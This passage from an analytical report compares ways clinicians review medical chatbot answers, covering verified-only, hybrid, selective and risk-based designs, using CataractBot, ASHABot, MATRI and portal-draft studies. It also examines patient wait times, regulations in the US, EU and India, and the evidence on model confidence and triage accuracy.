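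Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but if 3% of such chats needed stopping, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The study also excluded patients with emergencies, known pregnancies or mental health complaints, who were the most likely to need a stop. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed their behavior. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that without a control group, the study cannot show whether AMIE improved on usual care.

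AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its first suggestion was right in only 56%. A patient who skipped the disclaimers and took the first suggestion as the answer would have been wrong almost half the time. That may not matter much when the patient has a doctor on the line and an appointment within five days, but it would matter more if the patient had only the chatbot.

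The live supervisor was also more dependable than the doctor who was supposed to read the transcript later. Brodeur and colleagues sent each patient's doctor the transcript and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, the doctor reported not having had a chance to read either. Better software would help, since staff had to prepare the transcripts by hand and send them by email, but these lapses happened in a well-staffed research project at a leading hospital. In a verified-only design, the same lapse would have left the patient without an answer, but the patient would at least have noticed and could have phoned.

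Vedadi and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement than live supervision at the telehealth company Alan. At Alan, a general practitioner has to rate each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. That is soon enough to catch many mistakes before anyone acts on them, though Alan also keeps high-risk conversations away from the chatbot. Meeting the 15-minute limit requires doctors who are on duty for the purpose, so a surgeon who checks messages over lunch could not work this way.

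### AI-drafted replies in patient portals

The verified-only design is probably most common in patient portals at American hospitals. The software drafts each reply from the patient's message and parts of the medical record. The hospital needs no new rule about who is responsible, because the reply still comes from the clinician.

Two pilots from 2023 examined whether AI drafts save clinicians time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that Stanford clinicians used 20% of drafts on average and spent no less time on their replies, although they reported feeling less burdened and exhausted. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians at the University of California San Diego who had access to drafts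 spent about 22% more time reading and sent replies about 18% longer, without replying any faster. Clinicians would presumably use drafts from newer models more often, but somebody still has to read them, and experiments have shown that clinicians sometimes send AI drafts with serious errors left in.

This differs from g-AMIE's saving of 40% because g-AMIE conducts the whole interview, which takes up most of a consultation, whereas a portal draft saves only the typing. Most of CataractBot's questions are closer to portal messages. A doctor there can approve an answer in seconds, whether or not the patient has already seen it. A verified-only CataractBot would therefore take doctors little extra time per answer, but they would have to respond sooner.

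### What the rules require

Some rules require a professional to review AI advice, but few were written with a hybrid design in mind. OpenAI's policy once required "review by a qualified professional" for tailored medical advice, and since October 2025 it has required "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Neither version specifies when the professional has to act. "Involvement" is the looser term, and it surely covers a surgeon who wrote the source documents and checks the answers the same afternoon.

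Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, is stricter about timing. If a product gives consumers medical guidance, a qualified professional must review the content "prior to dissemination or finalization". General wellness advice, for example on sleep or exercise, is exempt. A hybrid design shows patients the answer before a clinician has reviewed it. Its developers could argue that an answer with a question mark beside it is not final until the tick appears, but by then a patient may already have acted on it, for example by taking a tablet.

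California regulates labelling instead. Since January 2025, under Assembly Bill 3030, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, and so is any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. A verified-only chatbot could therefore operate in California without an AI label. A hybrid chatbot would also be legal, but its first answer would need the full notice, not just a question-mark icon, because no provider has read it when it goes out. The law makes the verified-only design slightly more convenient for hospitals, but patients may never learn that an AI wrote the answer, and some of them mind that.

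A newer California law, Assembly Bill 489, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional when it does not. CataractBot's unverified answers would probably comply, since the icon shows that no doctor has checked them. Its corrected answers are a harder case, because the green tick appears on merged wording that no doctor has read.

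Illinois has gone further for psychotherapy. A state law of August 2025 bars licensed therapists from letting AI produce treatment recommendations that they have not reviewed and approved, and from letting it communicate therapeutically with clients at all. The law comes close to requiring the verified-only design, and might prohibit even an interview like g-AMIE's.

US federal law also favours designs in which a professional sees the answer before the patient does. Since 2016 it has exempted from medical device regulation some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but software that advises patients directly still falls outside it. Software that drafts answers for a doctor to review may therefore qualify. The developers of a hybrid chatbot,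 which answers patients instantly, would instead have to argue that it gives only general information and is not a medical device at all.

The European Union's AI Act leaves more room for later correction. It classes many AI medical devices as high-risk and requires their makers to let a person override or reverse what the system produces. It does not require anyone to approve each answer in advance, and a doctor who corrects an answer after two hours has arguably reversed it. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026.

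India's rules matter most for CataractBot, and on paper they are among the strictest. The Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, which the health ministry issued in March 2020, do not allow AI platforms to counsel patients or prescribe medicines. AI may assist a doctor, but the doctor has to deliver the final counselling directly. Read literally, this might exclude the hybrid design and even a verified-only one in which the doctor just taps "Yes". But the guidelines are older than chatbots like these, and the ministry was presumably thinking of software that replaces the doctor. The Sankara team can also say that a general answer about bathing is information, which a leaflet could provide, and not counselling.

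Much therefore depends on whether an answer is general information or advice to one person. CataractBot's answers come from general documents, but a patient who asks "Can I take my blood thinner tomorrow?" and reads "Yes" will take this as personal advice. If three trained raters could not always agree on what counts as individual advice, a hospital's lawyers should not expect a regulator to always agree with them.

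When a rule does require professional review, whether later review satisfies it depends on the purpose. Later review works nearly as well for making a named professional accountable for the advice or finding faults in the system, but to protect the patient, the check has to come before the patient acts. A hybrid design almost always manages this for a question about washing hair on the tenth day, but usually not for one about a tablet due in an hour. The doctor who reviews the tablet advice too late has to either approve what the patient has already done or tell the patient that the advice was wrong.

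## The case for sending only some questions to a clinician

Most of the checking at Sankara changed nothing. In the 24-week deployment, CataractBot sent staff 1,797 answers to check, and they accepted 76% of them. They rejected 319, but 145 of those were "I don't know" replies, which the bot could have forwarded without also sending staff its real answers. By Sachdeva and colleagues' figures, forwarding only the "I don't know" replies would have cut the staff's reading from 1,797 items to about 240. The other 174 rejected answers would have gone uncorrected, but only about 15 of the corrections to medical answers fixed a factual error, and many of those reflected one doctor's preference.

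India has only about seven doctors for every 10,000 people, according to Ho and Jain. A surgeon who spends time confirming routine answers, such as whether patients may drink tea, has less time for a patient with eye pain. Supporters of selective review would therefore send clinicians only the questions where a check is most likely to change the answer. But the system has to pick those questions before any clinician has seen them.

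### ASHABot: asking a person only when the chatbot has no answer

ASHABot runs on the same software as CataractBot but forwards only the questions it cannot answer. Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit, developed the bot with Microsoft and filled its knowledge base with government handbooks and guidelines. The bot's users are ASHAs, village health volunteers with three to four weeks of initial training. India has nearly a million of them. Their supervisors are auxiliary nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training and may cover several villages each. Ramjee and colleagues chose not to have the midwives check every answer because the midwives were already overstretched.

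A midwife has much less training than an eye surgeon, so the designers did not want to rely on a single midwife. When the bot replied "I don't know", it sent the question to several midwives and waited for at least three relevant replies that agreed. GPT-4 then combined these into one answer for the ASHA. If too few midwives replied, or if they split evenly, the bot asked additional midwives.

The study ran for 107 days between May and August 2024 in the Salumbar district of Rajasthan, with 20 ASHAs and 15 midwives. The ASHAs sent 1,612 clinical questions, and the bot forwarded the 264 that it could not answer. It sent the midwives 6,915 prompts asking them to take a question. They accepted 1,491 times and wrote 788 messages. Each question drew 2.3 replies on average, but the consensus rule required three, and only 19 of the 264 questions reached consensus.

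Those 19 answers arrived after 58.6 hours on average. The standard deviation was 99 hours, so a few very late answers probably raised the average, but even a single midwife's reply took about 31 hours. By the time a consensus answer came, the ASHA had usually found one elsewhere and often ignored the bot's. For urgent questions, ASHAs turned to their handbooks, the internet, a midwife or a doctor. One had accidentally given infants too much iron syrup, and a community health officer reassured her that an extra drop or two would do no harm. Another ASHA, who needed a list of hospitals offering free treatment, asked the bot three times and then sent people to the two she already knew.

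In interviews, the midwives explained why they had ignored so many questions. Nobody paid them to answer, and some found the questions too basic. Others feared the embarrassment of being on record as not knowing something simple, so they stayed silent rather than reply "I don't know". Some questions left out facts needed to answer them. One midwife did not say how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, because a woman with a high-risk pregnancy might need bed rest and the bot gave her no way to ask. Errors in transcribing voice messages also put midwives off. One skipped a question about the BCG vaccine because it was transcribed as "BCC", and she thought it was a vaccine she had never heard of.

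At Sankara, by contrast, staff left only 1.3% of medical questions unchecked. A surgeon there received questions from a patient they were about to operate on, and would have to face that patient after ignoring one. An ASHABot midwife received an anonymous question about a stranger, knowing that 14 others might answer it. The surgeon could also usually approve a finished answer with one tap, whereas the midwife had to write an answer to a question the bot could not handle. Selective review spares experts the easy questions, but those are also the quickest to check, so the questions that remain are harder than average.

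The team later changed the forwarding rules. According to Jain, the bot now sends each question to 10 midwives at once, adds 10 more after each of the next two hours, and stops after four hours if it has fewer than three relevant replies. The project also has more than 500 midwives to ask. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* says the combined answer arrives "within hours", which may be true under these rules but was not true in the study. The deadline limits the wait, but questions can still go unanswered, and neither account gives the share that now get an answer.

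Wrong answers were harder to notice than slow replies, because an ASHA who was still waiting knew that she had no answer. Before the study, Khushi Baby's field workers put 374 test questions to the bot and found 75 "I don't know" replies and 9 inaccurate answers. Under ASHABot's rule, midwives would have received the 75 questions but none of the nine. Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from discrepancies, such as conflicting doses, in government-approved documents. The team added doctor-verified answers to the knowledge base to override them.

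The ASHA who made a mistake with a vaccine also got her answer straight from the bot. In the published version, she had swapped two babies' vaccines, and the bot told her that she could give the missed vaccine the following month. The bot had an answer, so no midwife saw the question, whether or not the advice was good. ASHAs also checked the bot's answers less as the study went on, partly because its "I don't know" replies made them trust its other answers.

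Forwarding more questions to clinicians would not always have helped. The most active ASHA believed women should take iron tablets at night after food, and doubted the bot when it recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. Her midwife agreed with her, but Ramjee and colleagues judged the bot to be right.

A selective system can look safer than it is, because errors that never go to review are not counted. Researchers and Khushi Baby staff monitored the conversations during the study, but Ho and Jain now report more than 11,000 ASHAs and 50,000 questions, far too many to read. A clinician could instead check a random sample of the answers the bot did not forward. At the pilot's error rate of about 3%, a sample of 300 would include roughly nine wrong answers.

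### Sending the answers the model is unsure of

ASHABot replies "I don't know" when it finds no suitable passage, but a model can also find a passage and misread it. Developers might catch some of those cases by estimating how likely each answer is to be wrong and sending the doubtful ones to a clinician.

The simplest way to choose which questions to send is to ask the model how confident it is. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tried this on five models with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5, the best of them, answered 83% correctly and reported an average confidence of 81%. If a clinic had sent a doctor every GPT-5 answer with a stated confidence below 80%, the doctor would have seen about four-fifths of the mistakes, and the rest would have gone straight to patients.

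The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time. Its average confidence fell to 69%, but on almost a fifth of all the questions it picked a wrong option with high confidence. The test is a little unfair, since the questions did contain enough information and only the right option was missing. Patients' messages often have a more serious gap, such as no mention of diabetes. When the researchers added a warning to the original questions that clinical details might be missing, GPT-5's confidence barely changed.

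Developers can also measure uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times. If the answers differ, the model is probably uncertain. If they all agree, they can still be wrong, though people usually assume they are correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this assumption by drawing eight answers to each question from a small open model, Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight agreed 59% of the time, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Answers can agree and still be wrong because a model that learned something false from its training data will repeat it each time.

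Wang and colleagues propose examining the reasons behind the answers. They compare the eight explanations to see whether they support one another, then search for evidence against the agreed answer and have the model answer again with that evidence. Wrong answers changed 14% to 26.5% of the time and right ones only 3.3% to 5.5%. The system could then answer a little over half of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9%, and leave the rest to a person. Larger models make far fewer mistakes on exam questions, but the mistakes that remain may well be ones the model repeats every time. In the experiment, most of these repeated wrong answers stayed the same even after the model saw the opposing evidence.

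### Sending the questions where a mistake would be dangerous

A hospital can choose which answers a doctor checks by their risk of harm rather than their uncertainty. A doctor doesn't need to see an uncertain answer about sunglasses, but might want to see one about blood thinners even when the chatbot's confidence is high. The hospital can therefore release answers about food and bathing at once and hold back those about medication, pain or loss of vision.

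The text of a question doesn't always show whether a clinician needs to see it. For example, CataractBot received a question about how long swelling would take to go down after surgery. This is usually a routine question about healing, but it could also come from someone with an infection.

In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had models sort 300 real messages from an online doctor service into four groups: self-care at home, a booked visit, urgent review by a clinician within a day or two, and emergency care. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.475 on a measure that weights the four groups equally and gives 1 for perfect sorting. Agreement between two models was reliable for self-care but not for urgent review. A clinic could therefore release AI answers to the messages that both models label as self-care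 and send the rest to a clinician. These were small, cheap models, and a frontier model would presumably do better. But the researchers changed 38% of the labels that a larger model had first assigned, which suggests that urgency is hard to judge from a single message.

MATRI, a WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India, sorts messages by risk without making anyone wait for a clinician (Jha, Jain and colleagues, *MATRI*, 2026). It looks for danger signs, taking into account whether the user is pregnant, has recently given birth or is asking about a newborn. If it finds one, it sends text that clinicians wrote in advance, such as an instruction to go to hospital now. The model answers everything else from approved guidelines. Because the prewritten text is only a few dozen words long, clinicians can get it exactly right, and the most urgent messages receive the fastest reliable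 reply.

The team tested the sorting with 450 messages in English, Hindi and Assamese, based on 150 patient profiles from its partners. The system missed 31 of the 270 messages that called for same-day or emergency care. It missed only 3% of immediate emergencies but 20% of same-day cases. A woman whose message was missed would have received an ordinary, helpful-sounding answer when she needed to see a doctor urgently. The system also raised false alarms for 24 of the 180 harmless messages.

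More than half of the alarms came from a second check, which scans the model's finished answer for signs of danger. Checking only the incoming questions would have caught far fewer cases, so a hospital that sorts questions by risk should probably check the answers too.

Real danger signs were rare. Among 781 questions from actual users, the system sent an expert-written reply to 17, and experts agreed with 15 of those decisions. Even if the developers made the system cautious enough to flag five times as many, a nurse who followed up every one would see only about one message in nine. That is a strong argument for accepting many false alarms, since a needless review takes a few minutes and a missed case could be fatal.

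### Reusing answers that a clinician has already approved

Patients having the same operation tend to ask the same questions, so a hospital can have a clinician approve an answer once and then reuse it. The newer version of CataractBot uses such pre-verified answers. According to Jain's slides, the software first removes personal details from an approved answer and checks that it applies to patients in general. It then generates other phrasings of the question and tests whether the answer fits each one. When a new question arrives, the software retrieves the 20 most similar stored questions, ranks them, and checks whether the best match has a suitable and complete answer.

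If the bot finds a matching stored answer, it shows it to the patient and asks whether it helps. In Ho and Jain's example, a patient writes "surgery is done. Can I shampoo?" and the bot offers the answer that a doctor gave someone else about washing their hair. If the patient taps "Yes", no doctor has to do anything. Within seconds, the patient has an answer that a doctor has read, which neither the hybrid nor the verified-only design can offer for a new question.

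However, the doctor approved the answer for a different patient. The surgeon who approved "two weeks" may have been thinking of an eye that was healing normally, and advice about one blood thinner may be wrong for another. The patient's tap offers little protection, because people can tell whether an answer addresses their question but not whether their diabetes or last year's eye injury changes the answer. A patient who sees the doctor's approval may also assume that the doctor considered their case, and so have less reason to hesitate. A badly matched answer could therefore do more harm than one with a question mark beside it.

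The software's check for general answers should exclude the most personal ones, such as which lens a patient will receive. Sachdeva and colleagues also suggest storing each surgeon's answers separately, or using standard answers with blanks for each surgeon's preferred number of days. Either approach would stop one surgeon's patients from receiving another's advice about bathing. To handle differences between patients, the bot would need to ask about them or read the medical record before offering a match.

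Sachdeva and colleagues propose sending doctor-approved answers before patients ask. Questions at Sankara peaked the day before surgery and covered much the same subjects each time, so the bot could send advice about food and medication that morning instead of a reminder that it is available. Patients would still have other questions, but fewer would have to choose between waiting for a doctor and trusting an unchecked answer.

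### The argument for no routine check

Some people think clinicians should stop checking AI answers once the AI is good enough, and that it soon will be. In August 2026 the physician Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and others argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, in five tasks: gathering information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They contend that when a machine consistently outperforms people, adding a person makes the result worse. Khosla invests in AI companies, so he stands to gain if hospitals adopt this view.

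The supporting evidence is substantial. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists studies in which AMIE beat physicians in simulated consultations, OpenAI's o3 had the highest diagnosis rate on complex cases, and a system that coordinates several steps of diagnosis improved accuracy at lower cost. In the g-AMIE study, the overseeing physicians' edits made the system's diagnoses worse more often than better.

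But in most of these studies, the AI either received a well-organised case or could build one through a long interview. A patient messaging a chatbot may send only two words, such as "For operation", a message in CataractBot's logs. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that language models do well with a classic case presentation but may be unsafe with incomplete information. He advises patients not to use public models for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care.

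Ranji's main example is ChatGPT Health, which answers alone and leaves it to the user to find a doctor. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports the first independent safety evaluation, which tested the version launched in January 2026. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of emergencies overall. Its advice was much more likely to become less urgent when the scenario played down the symptoms, and messages directing suicidal users to crisis support appeared inconsistently. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so these figures may not reflect current performance. Models also differ widely. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health test, the share of answers with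 a harmful statement or omission ranged from 12.8% to 90.8% across models.

Even the *JAMA* essay does not claim that hospitals can drop their clinicians now. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the essay forecasts autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030. The summary adds that American insurers have no way to pay for care without a clinician, and that liability rules still assume a human supervisor.

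Companies that let AI talk to patients alone usually add some way to reach a person. Counsel Health's chatbot can refer users to a physician, for a fee. Infinitus, which makes AI agents that phone patients, has a separate program that monitors each call for warning signs. According to Infinitus' *Introducing Clinical Escalations*, this program reassesses the urgency at every turn, using everything the patient has said so far, and never lowers its rating once it reaches the highest level. A patient who mentions chest pain and then insists it is nothing therefore cannot cancel the alarm, which is a sensible response to the weakness found in the ChatGPT Health test. Fierce Healthcare's *Infinitus launches risk detection system to ensure appropriate patient triage* reports that Accompany Health, which provides care at home to people with complex needs, is piloting the program. Infinitus has an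 interest in describing its product well, so independent tests would have to show how many warning signs the program misses.

Letting patients ask for a clinician is a weaker safeguard, because people rarely ask for a second opinion on an answer that has just reassured them. The ASHA who mixed up the vaccines, for example, could have phoned her midwife at any time but didn't.

Utah is moving in stages towards letting AI renew prescriptions without supervision. Axios reported that in spring 2026 the program was still in its first phase, in which a human had to approve every renewal. The state medical board nevertheless called for the program's suspension, saying that it "potentially places Utah citizens at risk", and the agencies in charge refused. As long as people review every renewal, the state can count how many of the AI's decisions they reverse and use that number to decide which renewals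 still need a clinician.

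## What patients do while they wait

Ramjee and colleagues rejected a verified-only CataractBot because hospital staff expected waiting patients to phone or go online instead. CataractBot's two studies measured the wait well but provide much less evidence about what people did during it.

### How long CataractBot's users waited

Ramjee and colleagues timed the pilot, and Sachdeva and colleagues timed the 24-week deployment. The standard deviations in brackets show how far individual times typically fell from the mean.

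| Mean time (standard deviation) | Pilot | 24-week deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Bot's first answer | 11.8 seconds (10.2) | 9.3 seconds (4.9) |
| Expert's verification | 163 minutes (172) | 160 minutes (135) |
| Verification when the expert accepted the answer | 151 minutes (147) | 159 minutes (133) |
| Verification when the expert changed or rejected it | 191 minutes (172) | 163 minutes (142) |

Mean verification times are a poor guide to how long any one patient will wait. In the pilot, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Waits can't be negative, so some must have been more than twice the mean.

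In the larger deployment, the typical wait was probably longer than the mean. Doctors took two hours and 39 minutes on average, but about 52% of medical questions were still unverified after three hours, when escalation begins. This is possible if the other replies came quickly. For example, if half of all verifications took 25 minutes and the other half took just under five hours, the mean and standard deviation would match those in the table, but no patient would have waited close to 160 minutes.

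Nights and operating days presumably account for many of the longest waits. Pilot users sent questions until about 11 pm, and a doctor who doesn't check the phone until the 8 am reminder would answer an 11 pm question nine hours later. The averages also leave out questions that staff never finished handling. Staff rejected 319 answers in the deployment but corrected only 301. For the other 18, the user saw a red cross and a request to wait for a correction that never came.

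In the pilot, patients waited about 40 minutes longer when the expert changed the answer than when the expert accepted it, so patients with a faulty answer had it the longest. The gap almost disappeared in the larger deployment, where experts on average typed a correction within two minutes of rejecting an answer.

### Why a 20-second check can take hours

Almost all of the delay in getting a verified answer is the time until a doctor next looks at the phone. In the 24-week deployment, the experts together received about 11 answers a day. At 20 seconds each, the high end of one doctor's estimate, checking them all would take less than four minutes a day. If one person had waited for questions full time, patients would have had nearly every verified answer within a minute.

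Suppose a single doctor clears everything pending at 8 am, 1 pm and 4 pm, while patients ask questions at a steady rate from 7 am to 11 pm. A question sent at 9 am waits four hours for its 20-second check, and one sent at 5 pm waits 15 hours. The average wait over the day is about six and a half hours, mostly because of questions sent after 4 pm. The table shows how that average changes when one factor changes at a time.

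| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| Each check takes 10 seconds, not 20 | 10 seconds less |
| The doctor is operating and misses the 1 pm look | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| A second doctor answers anything three hours old, until 9 pm | 4 hours 56 minutes |
| The first doctor also looks at 9 pm | 3 hours 8 minutes |

The Sankara staff did better than this hypothetical doctor because they checked the bot more often. Four of the six pilot experts were happy to use it at any hour, but the other two were reluctant to use it after work. They also avoided taking out their phones in front of patients, who might think they were on personal business. A hospital that wanted short waits in a verified-only design would have to change these habits or pay someone to be on duty in the evening. Escalation to a second doctor has limited benefit because it begins only after three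 hours. Sankara could shorten that limit, but the second doctor would have to verify more of the answers.

The number of doctors and the time per check start to matter when there are many more questions. Sankara's Bangalore hospital performs more than 50 cataract operations a day, and the patient-attendant pairs who used the bot received between six and seven answers each. If every family used it as much, doctors and coordinators would have to check about 330 answers a day, which would take nearly two hours. They could not fit that into a short break, especially as the questions come in bursts. Most of the logistical questions that staff ignored came in the rush on the day before surgery.

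On American patient portals, too, quicker writing does little to shorten the wait. Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, summarises a study of 983,154 first replies to patients at Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which introduced AI drafts in December 2024. Their introduction was associated with an 8.6% increase in the overall time to a reply, although replies that clinicians wrote with a draft came 29.5% sooner. Clinicians may have used the drafts mainly for easy messages, which would exaggerate the 29.5% figure. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, a study of 75 health professionals in New York, drafts shortened the time to a reply by only about 7%.

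Using a Columbia draft also made clinicians 4.5 percentage points more likely to reply after hours to a message that arrived outside working hours. Like the extra look at 9 pm, an after-hours reply shortens the patient's wait but takes up part of the doctor's evening.

### How long portal patients wait

Portal replies vary even more than CataractBot's. In the Massachusetts data, about a quarter of White patients' answered message threads got a reply within an hour, but Rotenstein and colleagues also found that the slowest 1% of first replies took more than 11 days. Many institutions set a standard of three business days, which would be too long for someone with a question about an operation the next day.

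Some messages never get a reply. epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026) summarises a study of 3.6 million message threads from 2021 to 2023, in which 77.5% received a reply from anyone on the care team. Some of the remaining patients may have received a phone call instead. Long messages were more than twice as likely as very short ones to get a reply from the doctor the patient had written to. A chatbot that sends every medical question to the surgeon avoids this sorting by length, which helps people who write only "For operation".

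Patients wrote 153% more messages to providers in 2025 than in 2020, according to *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026), and office visits rose over the same period. A hospital that introduced a verified-only chatbot could not count on a drop in messages or visits to give clinicians time to check its answers.

### Who waits and who looks elsewhere

In the pilot interviews, many people said they were "okay to wait" for busy doctors when the question was not urgent. One attendant said, "It's not like there's some dedicated doctor monitoring it all the time", and added that if there were, nobody would need the bot. A few people hardly noticed the delay because they asked a question, put the phone away and read the verified answer when they were next free. They cared more about being notified that the doctor had replied than about how quickly the reply came.

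People with urgent questions, such as the attendant with eye drops due every two hours, were less patient, and some checked the bot's answer on Google. People's willingness to wait depended mostly on how soon they needed to act, so the same person might wait happily for advice on yoga but not on eye drops.

However, most of the people who were content to wait already had an answer. Waiting for a green tick on an answer of "10 days" is different from waiting with no answer at all. The closest these studies come to a verified-only design is the "I don't know" reply, which left the user without an answer until a member of staff supplied one. Pilot users received 57 of these replies, and Ramjee and colleagues report that people then turned to Google, friends and family.

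In the larger deployment, some people also kept asking the bot. Sachdeva and colleagues describe this as common on the day before surgery, when families were expecting a call about the time of the operation. An attendant would ask when to come to the hospital, get "I don't know", and then tap one suggested question after another. One did this nine times and at one point asked for the inpatient department's phone number, presumably to call. These repeated questions went to the same coordinators who were already behind, which slowed their replies further.

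This supports the hospital staff's prediction, though not conclusively. "I don't know" suggests that the hospital's system has failed. A verified-only bot could instead say that the surgeon has the question and will reply by six o'clock, which might keep more people from searching. The questions were also not typical, since many concerned the time of an operation the next morning, which almost anyone would be impatient to know.

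Patients who search Google may still want to hear from the doctor. Four pilot participants were used to searching online and reserved CataractBot for questions that needed an expert, such as when to resume *anulom vilom*, a yogic breathing exercise. An instant answer would be of little use to them, because they could find one themselves and were using the bot to reach the surgeon. A few others used it to write to the doctor, and one patient asked for a call.

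Surveys of AI users show that speed attracts people but provide little evidence about what they do while they wait. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) surveyed 5,660 adults in late 2025. Among those who had recently used AI for health, 71% said they wanted answers quickly, and 42% wanted help outside normal business hours. Only 16% said they could not reach a doctor or other provider, so most had other reasons for turning to AI. Another finding was that 14% had skipped seeing a provider they would otherwise have seen because of the AI's advice. If a hospital's chatbot makes people wait, some may get an answer elsewhere and never return for the verified one.

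OpenAI has also reported that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey*. That share is close to what one would expect if people asked questions whenever they were awake, because a clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for almost two-thirds of the hours between 7 am and 11 pm. The figure is therefore not strong evidence that people turn to ChatGPT because the clinic is closed.

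Better data come from people waiting for test results. *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2025) used the access logs of a Tennessee hospital's portal to measure how often patients looked for a result before it arrived. They did so for about 26% of the results they eventually read, and for 39% of the most sensitive ones, such as biopsy reports. Patients who had checked early were also more likely to message a clinician within a day of reading the result (21% against 14%), so early checking was associated with more work for clinicians. Waiting for a biopsy report is not much like waiting for an answer to a minor question, such as one about shampoo, and portal logs cannot show whether patients searched the web while they waited.

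It's harder to say whether slow replies harm patients' health. The review *Capturing the Impact of Patient Portals* describes one study in which patients who sent more than two messages to clinics that answered fewer than 75% of them had more emergency visits and hospital readmissions within 90 days. The missing replies may have contributed, but sicker patients also write more often. The review also cites a study in which phone calls to clinics rose along with messages, so giving patients another way to ask questions does not necessarily reduce calls.

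### Making the wait safer

A hospital can tell patients when to expect a reply. *The Rules of Engagement*, a study of experienced portal users, describes a notice at an American medical centre that tells patients to message only about non-urgent matters, expect a reply within 24 to 48 hours, and call 911 in an emergency. A chatbot could give a more precise time, since the hospital knows which days each surgeon operates. But it should give a time that nearly all replies will meet, not the average. If CataractBot had promised a doctor's reply within three hours, doctors would have missed that deadline for more than half of the medical questions.

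Some patients send urgent messages even when told not to. The US Department of Veterans Affairs tells its patients not to use secure messaging for urgent problems, but *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* found an urgent medical matter in 3 of 70 message threads. It suggests, among other things, a notice that patients must view before sending a message. A chatbot can do better than a fixed notice by checking each message for danger signs and sending prewritten emergency instructions, as MATRI does. A verified-only design needs this feature more than a hybrid one, because the patient may get no other reply for hours.

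Hospitals can also answer some messages sooner than others. *Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review* evaluates a British cancer service in which patients report symptoms online and serious reports raise a red alert. Staff reviewed all 69 red alerts that arrived in working hours, with a median first response time of 47 minutes. The slowest response took six hours, but patients could use a telephone helpline. Two other patients reported nothing serious in the morning and went to hospital later the same day, one with acute abdominal pain and the other with a fever and a low white blood cell count. A chatbot's holding message should therefore tell patients what to do if their symptoms get worse.

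Many questions that arrive at night can probably wait until morning. *Real-World Analysis of Organ Transplantation-Specific Agent Based on Large Language Model* examined 694 questions that people sent to an AI agent for transplant patients between 6 pm and 8 am. Roughly 40% were about diet and lifestyle. Another 43% were general questions about recovery, including symptoms, and a hospital could not safely leave all of those unanswered overnight.

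General reading material may help patients understand their situation, but it does little to stop them from asking questions. A plainer educational format reduced messages about primary care tests by only 0.8% in *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients*, a study of 829,902 test results from 2024.

Asking the patient useful questions is a better use of the time, as guardrailed AMIE's interviews show, and people may prefer it. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 8 of 10 participants preferred a chatbot that answered after four turns of clarifying questions over one that answered first. Four turns take only minutes, so this doesn't show that people would prefer to wait hours for an answer. The researchers later tested versions that also gave immediate answers, because some questions didn't need that discussion.

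CataractBot's doctors often needed these details. In the larger deployment, about 9% of their corrections included a question for the patient, such as what a garbled message meant. Patients received these questions after waiting for hours, and the bot could not follow the conversation well enough to use their replies. In the pilot, another attendant asked whether the operation could wait until February and was told only "Please come and check", which would have meant a hospital visit of two or three hours. The pilot's enrolment form had a field for details such as diabetes, but nobody filled it in because there was too little time at the appointment.

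## How verification and correction change trust

Suppose a CataractBot user reads that they can wash their hair after 10 days, and a doctor later changes this to two weeks. The correction can affect the user's trust in the verified answer, in the bot's next unverified answer, and in the hospital or surgeon, possibly in different directions. The user may feel sure about the two weeks and think better of the surgeon, who evidently reads the messages, but doubt any answer marked with a question mark.

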